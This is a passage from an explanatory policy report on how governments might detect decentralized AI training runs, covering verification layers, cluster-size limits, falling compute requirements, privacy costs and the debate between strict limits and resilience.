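Taps and sensors depend most on chips being concentrated in large facilities. Someone has to install them, protect them from tampering and analyze the results, which is much easier in one building with 10,000 chips than in 625 buildings with 16 each. They also can't monitor a site the verifier doesn't know exists. To find hidden chips, both layers rely on tracking chips from the factory onward or on servers that block prohibited work.

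Security features built into the chip suit scattered hardware better because they stay with the chip wherever it goes. But Baker and colleagues expect the features in current chips to have flaws that a determined government could exploit, and some flaws can't be repaired after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion at the price they use.

The three layers based on people could be ready soonest. Baker and colleagues think these layers could remain useful even if a developer escaped the ones that focus on AI chips by training a model on thousands of consumer devices, because such a network would probably involve many accomplices. But they say the effectiveness of all three is unclear. Rahman is more confident and ranks whistleblowing and intelligence work among the best countermeasures to scattered training. Neither assessment is based on a test against a real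 or simulated scattered training run.

Intelligence work is the only one of the six layers that doesn't need the other country's cooperation. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China each verify compliance independently, using their own agencies and all the information collected by the treaty's technical body. Like earlier arms-control treaties, it would also forbid them from interfering with each other's satellites and other remote monitoring.

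The six layers are meant for operations that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Baker and colleagues count chips in different places as one cluster if a single organization controls them, so the layers are also meant to cover large scattered runs. Rahman's 34-site run is too small to fall within that scope, although it could still reach the European Union's threshold within two years.

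## How far monitoring would have to reach for runs of different sizes

How much monitoring a government needs depends on the smallest run it has to detect and on how much developers want to hide their runs. Developers have little reason to scatter their chips if they only have to report large runs, but a strong reason if those runs are banned. Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to stay in a few big data centers while they are legal, and to become covert and highly distributed if governments prohibit them. They think a ban might require monitoring even fairly small data centers, since several sites with around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together.

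### Matching the limit to the run

If a government ignores clusters below a certain size, a developer who wants to stay hidden has to divide its chips among sites below that limit. The table shows how many sites it would need. The figures are calculated from the assumptions of the earlier 10^26 FLOP example: H100s run for 100 days at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak speed, and there is no penalty for spreading them out. The prices assume Colossus's average of $35,000 per chip.

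| Largest cluster the government ignores | Cost of that cluster | Sites for 10^26 FLOP | Sites for 10^25 | Sites for 10^24 | Sites for 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | $350 million | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 H100s | $35 million | 29 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 H100s | $3.5 million | 290 | 29 | 3 | 1 |
| 16 H100s | $560,000 | 1,800 | 180 | 18 | 2 |
| 1 H100 | $35,000 | 29,000 | 2,900 | 290 | 29 |

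If the size limit for unmonitored clusters only forces a developer to split a run across three sites, it barely hinders the developer. A project spread across a few dozen sites needs enough premises, equipment and staff that someone may report it, although nobody has measured how likely that is. If a few dozen sites are enough to expose a project, a government can catch runs of 10^26 FLOP while leaving clusters of up to 1,000 chips unmonitored. To catch runs of 10^25 FLOP, it would have to lower the limit to about 100 chips, and to catch runs of 10^24 FLOP, to 16 or below.

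Developers are harder to catch if they train for longer. A two-year run needs about a seventh as many chips, so under a 16-chip limit, a 10^24 FLOP run would need three sites instead of 18.

The next table estimates who would come under monitoring at each level. Each row adds to the groups above it.

| Smallest run to catch | Largest cluster ignored | Who comes under monitoring | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
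| 10^26 FLOP | 1,000 H100s | Large cloud and AI companies, the best-funded startups | Arithmetic, from the cost of a cluster |
| 10^25 FLOP | 100 H100s | Smaller cloud companies, many AI startups, universities | Sourced for universities, arithmetic for companies |
| 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | Single research groups and small firms, but few individuals | Sourced for individuals, arithmetic for the rest |
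| 10^23 FLOP | 1 H100 | Anyone with two or more data-center chips | Arithmetic |
| 10^22 FLOP | None | Households with gaming cards | Arithmetic |

The entry for universities relies on Hyperdimensional's figure of a few hundred GPUs at most. The entry for individuals relies on Scher and colleagues, who chose a limit of 16 chips partly to spare hobbyists. They also considered lower limits increasingly impractical to enforce, but said the limit might have to drop to eight chips, the number in one standard server.

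A lower limit requires more extensive monitoring. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a government could rely mainly on developers' reports, cloud companies' customer records and records of large chip sales. At 10^25, it would also need a register of medium-sized clusters, and cloud companies would have to compare their records. At 10^24, clusters are too small to find by looking for buildings, so the government would need something close to a registry of every data-center chip.

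Households would be the last place monitoring had to reach, because gaming cards are slow. An RTX 4090 has about a sixth of an H100's peak speed, and GPUs in Pluralis's 8-billion-parameter run achieved only 24 percent of their peak. At 24 percent of peak, a 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 29,000 RTX 4090s. A developer who bought that many would appear in sellers' records, and one who recruited volunteers would have to advertise, so a monitor could detect either without watching anyone's home computer. A 10^22 FLOP run of the same length would take only about 30 cards, so those signs might not reveal it.

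*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for monitoring training through chips, said that governments might need a different regulatory model if bad actors could do large-scale training on consumer chips. It raised the option of permanently attaching a monitoring processor to each card. This would work only on cards that an authority could find.

### How quickly a limit goes out of date

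The compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls each year as researchers improve training methods and data. If it falls by a factor of r each year, the time for a tenfold fall is

years = ln(10) / ln(r).

If the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three each year, it falls by a factor of ten in 2.1 years. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in about two years and 10^24 in a little over four. To keep catching equally capable models, a government that now ignores clusters below 1,000 chips would have to lower its limit to 100 chips in about two years, 10 in four and a single chip in six. Its monitoring would reach universities first, then individual research groups, then people with a couple of chips in a workstation.

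Threefold is a mid-range estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, based on a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several others, including one from image recognition, where the compute needed for a fixed score halved every nine months. Another is based on the price of running open models that reach the same score on GPQA Diamond, adjusted for cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares the training compute of models with similar capabilities, but it has little data for this comparison and describes the method as quite unreliable. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI cites estimates from three- to 60-fold.

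| Estimate | Yearly fall | Time for a tenfold fall (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2–6× | 1.3–3.3 years |
| Image recognition | 2.5× (range 1.4–8×) | 2.5 years (1.1–6.9) |
| Price of running open models | 3.2× (range 1.5–6.8×) | 2.0 years (1.2–5.3) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 10× (range 2–400×) | 1.0 year (0.4–3.3) |
| *The Closing Window* | 3–60× | 0.6–2.1 years |

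These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The open-model figure, for example, measures the cost of running a model, which developers can lower by training a small model for longer. Without the adjustment for hardware, prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year.

A single yearly rate may also exaggerate how quickly small runs catch up. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help large runs more than small ones. Only about 2.6-fold of the 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 did not depend on scale, which is roughly 9 percent a year. If only that part of future progress reached small runs, the computing they need would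 take more than 25 years to fall tenfold. That estimate is probably too slow, since small models have improved a great deal, but it is a good reason to be cautious about applying the threefold rate to runs on a few chips.

Barnett argues that compute-based rules would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A single RTX 4090 running for 100 days at 40 percent of its peak performs about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. If the compute needed to train an equivalent model fell to a third each year, then in about 11 years such a run could match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today. If it fell to a tenth each year, this would take about five years. The model might still not fit in the card's 24 GB of memory.

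Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. If a regulator lowered the limit on a fixed schedule, such a jump could suddenly leave it far too high.

Cheaper computing is a reason to raise a limit instead, as Ball's objection to thresholds showed. Hyperdimensional notes that later versions of California's SB 1047 combined the compute threshold with a training cost of $100 million, which would have raised the effective threshold over time. That would have spared small developers but also exempted increasingly capable models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that compute thresholds may need very frequent updates and that lawmakers should not use them alone. It considers risk evaluations and a model's observed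 effects promising additions, though the developer of an open model may not know how people use it.

The research restrictions in the draft treaty would slow the fall itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work, and thinks governments would need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. Keeping the chip limit high enough to spare small owners would therefore mean monitoring researchers instead.

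### What reaching further down would cost

Registration burdens small developers less than any restrictions that follow it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that requiring registration gives the government a much better view of AI development, and that the main drawback is that some companies do more paperwork than regulators intended. It calls for careful cost-benefit analysis before governments restrict how developers can release their models.

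The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require far more than registration. To get approval for a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to show officials all its training code and data and use only methods on an approved list. A company fine-tuning a model for its own customers might meet these requirements, but a university group testing a new training method would need officials to add the method to the list or grant an exception.

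Barnett also suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and steering those buyers toward cloud services, because chips in large data centers are easier to track. Small developers would keep access to computing, but they would depend on the companies that many of them hope to compete with.

Privacy becomes a bigger problem as monitoring reaches smaller users. Sastry and colleagues warn that showing authorities what people compute could expose companies' trade secrets and activities that individuals have a legitimate interest in keeping private. Cloud customers already want assurance that their providers aren't stealing their work, and governments may not want to disclose what their military data centers do.

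Monitors can answer part of this objection by measuring only physical signals. The classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* never reads the model's weights or training data, which protects the content of the work. But it still reveals that a customer is training a model, and when, which a startup may want to hide from competitors. Collecting even this information from a private home would be intrusive.

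Monitoring also gives power to the authority that does it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the mechanisms with the strongest verification and enforcement also raise the most severe political objections. It cites earlier researchers' warnings that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse a chip registry and that centralized control over computing could entrench existing inequalities of power. Countries with little computing power would have little influence. Under the draft treaty, the governing council would start with only the United States and China, each with a veto.

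### What decentralized training offers

Strict limits would also sacrifice possible benefits. Hyperdimensional gives the example of universities, which could do much larger projects by combining their clusters. Ten universities with 300 H100s each could complete a run of about 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk, in 100 days. A cluster limit low enough to catch a secret run of that size would therefore also cover the universities.

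Kryś and colleagues think the clearest advantage of decentralized training may be using private data. People and companies hold vast stores of conversations, vehicle data and camera recordings that they hesitate to share with AI developers. With low-communication training, each owner could train on its own data and send only weight updates. The resulting models might suit local needs better, and countries could cooperate without sending data across borders. How private this would be depends on what others could infer from the updates. The large public runs described earlier did not test this approach, because their organizers chose the training text.

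They argue that widespread access to AI could protect people and countries from economic and political disempowerment, and that cheap, collectively owned models could provide that access. But they also expect the largest companies to keep their lead. If that happens, a collectively owned model would do little to limit the power of whoever owns the best one, though it could still give people an alternative to a company's service.

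### The case for strict limits

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse a system that centralizes chips and tracks researchers. They argue that the current path is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could give perhaps one to ten people unrivaled power. To reduce the risk of abuse, they propose narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries. Their argument will persuade only people who already think superintelligence may arrive soon, because anyone else would be accepting surveillance to prevent a danger they consider speculative.

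Barnett answers the privacy objection by arguing that monitoring training early, while it still needs many chips, would spare people much more intrusive monitoring later. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but running it takes only a few, so once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor every small cluster that could run it. Ordering the developer to delete it would not be enough, because the weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone.

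He also argues that governments should not wait for a clear warning, because nobody can say in advance how many untracked chips are too many or what a new model will be able to do. His near-term proposals are milder than the treaty and include locating existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated and developing better monitoring tools. He concedes that comprehensive monitoring is less useful to governments that would accept much less certainty, for example by relying on legal liability or companies' own safety reports.

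### Accepting that small runs go unseen

A government could instead monitor only the largest runs and prepare for what smaller ones produce. Kryś and colleagues propose judging decentralized AI by its "marginal risk", the danger it adds to what people can already do with other technology, and take no position on whether it is good or bad overall. Their case for leaving decentralized projects alone assumes that the projects lag well behind the frontier and that defenses keep up, so they also call for more research on how society can withstand the spread of AI capabilities.

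By that test, Covenant-72B added little risk, because anyone could already download many models trained with more than twice as much compute. A decentralized run would add more risk if it produced a model more dangerous than any already available.

Scher and colleagues doubt that defenses would be enough, because some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may favor attackers. Defenders might eventually win in other areas, for example by securing critical computer systems, but attackers could have capable AI before defenders finish that work.

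Much of this disagreement is about time. Suppose that scattered runs start from the 1,000-fold gap in training compute that Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 and grow fivefold a year, as they did between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, while the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. They would match the frontier models of late 2025 after

ln(1,000) / ln(5 × 3) ≈ 2.6 years.

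The delay would be 1.8 years with a tenfold yearly fall and three years with a twofold fall. If frontier runs also grew fivefold a year, scattered runs would still be 1,000 times smaller than the newest ones. The delay would be longer if scattered training wastes compute or if new methods help small runs less.

People who favor resilience need the delay to be long enough to learn what frontier models can do and build defenses before scattered runs catch up. Epoch AI expects better methods and hardware to help scattered runs avoid falling far behind, which would leave less time than the gap in compute suggests. Even a delay of several years may not satisfy supporters of strict limits, because they believe some models would be catastrophic whenever they appeared. Ball's case for adaptation depends less on the delay, because cheaper computing and better small models would spread capabilities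 even if scattered training never worked at large scale.

A developer who starts from a model someone else has released faces none of these delays, and that model can be far larger than any that volunteers have pretrained. The draft treaty limits further training to 10^23 FLOP, which 29 H100s could reach in 100 days.
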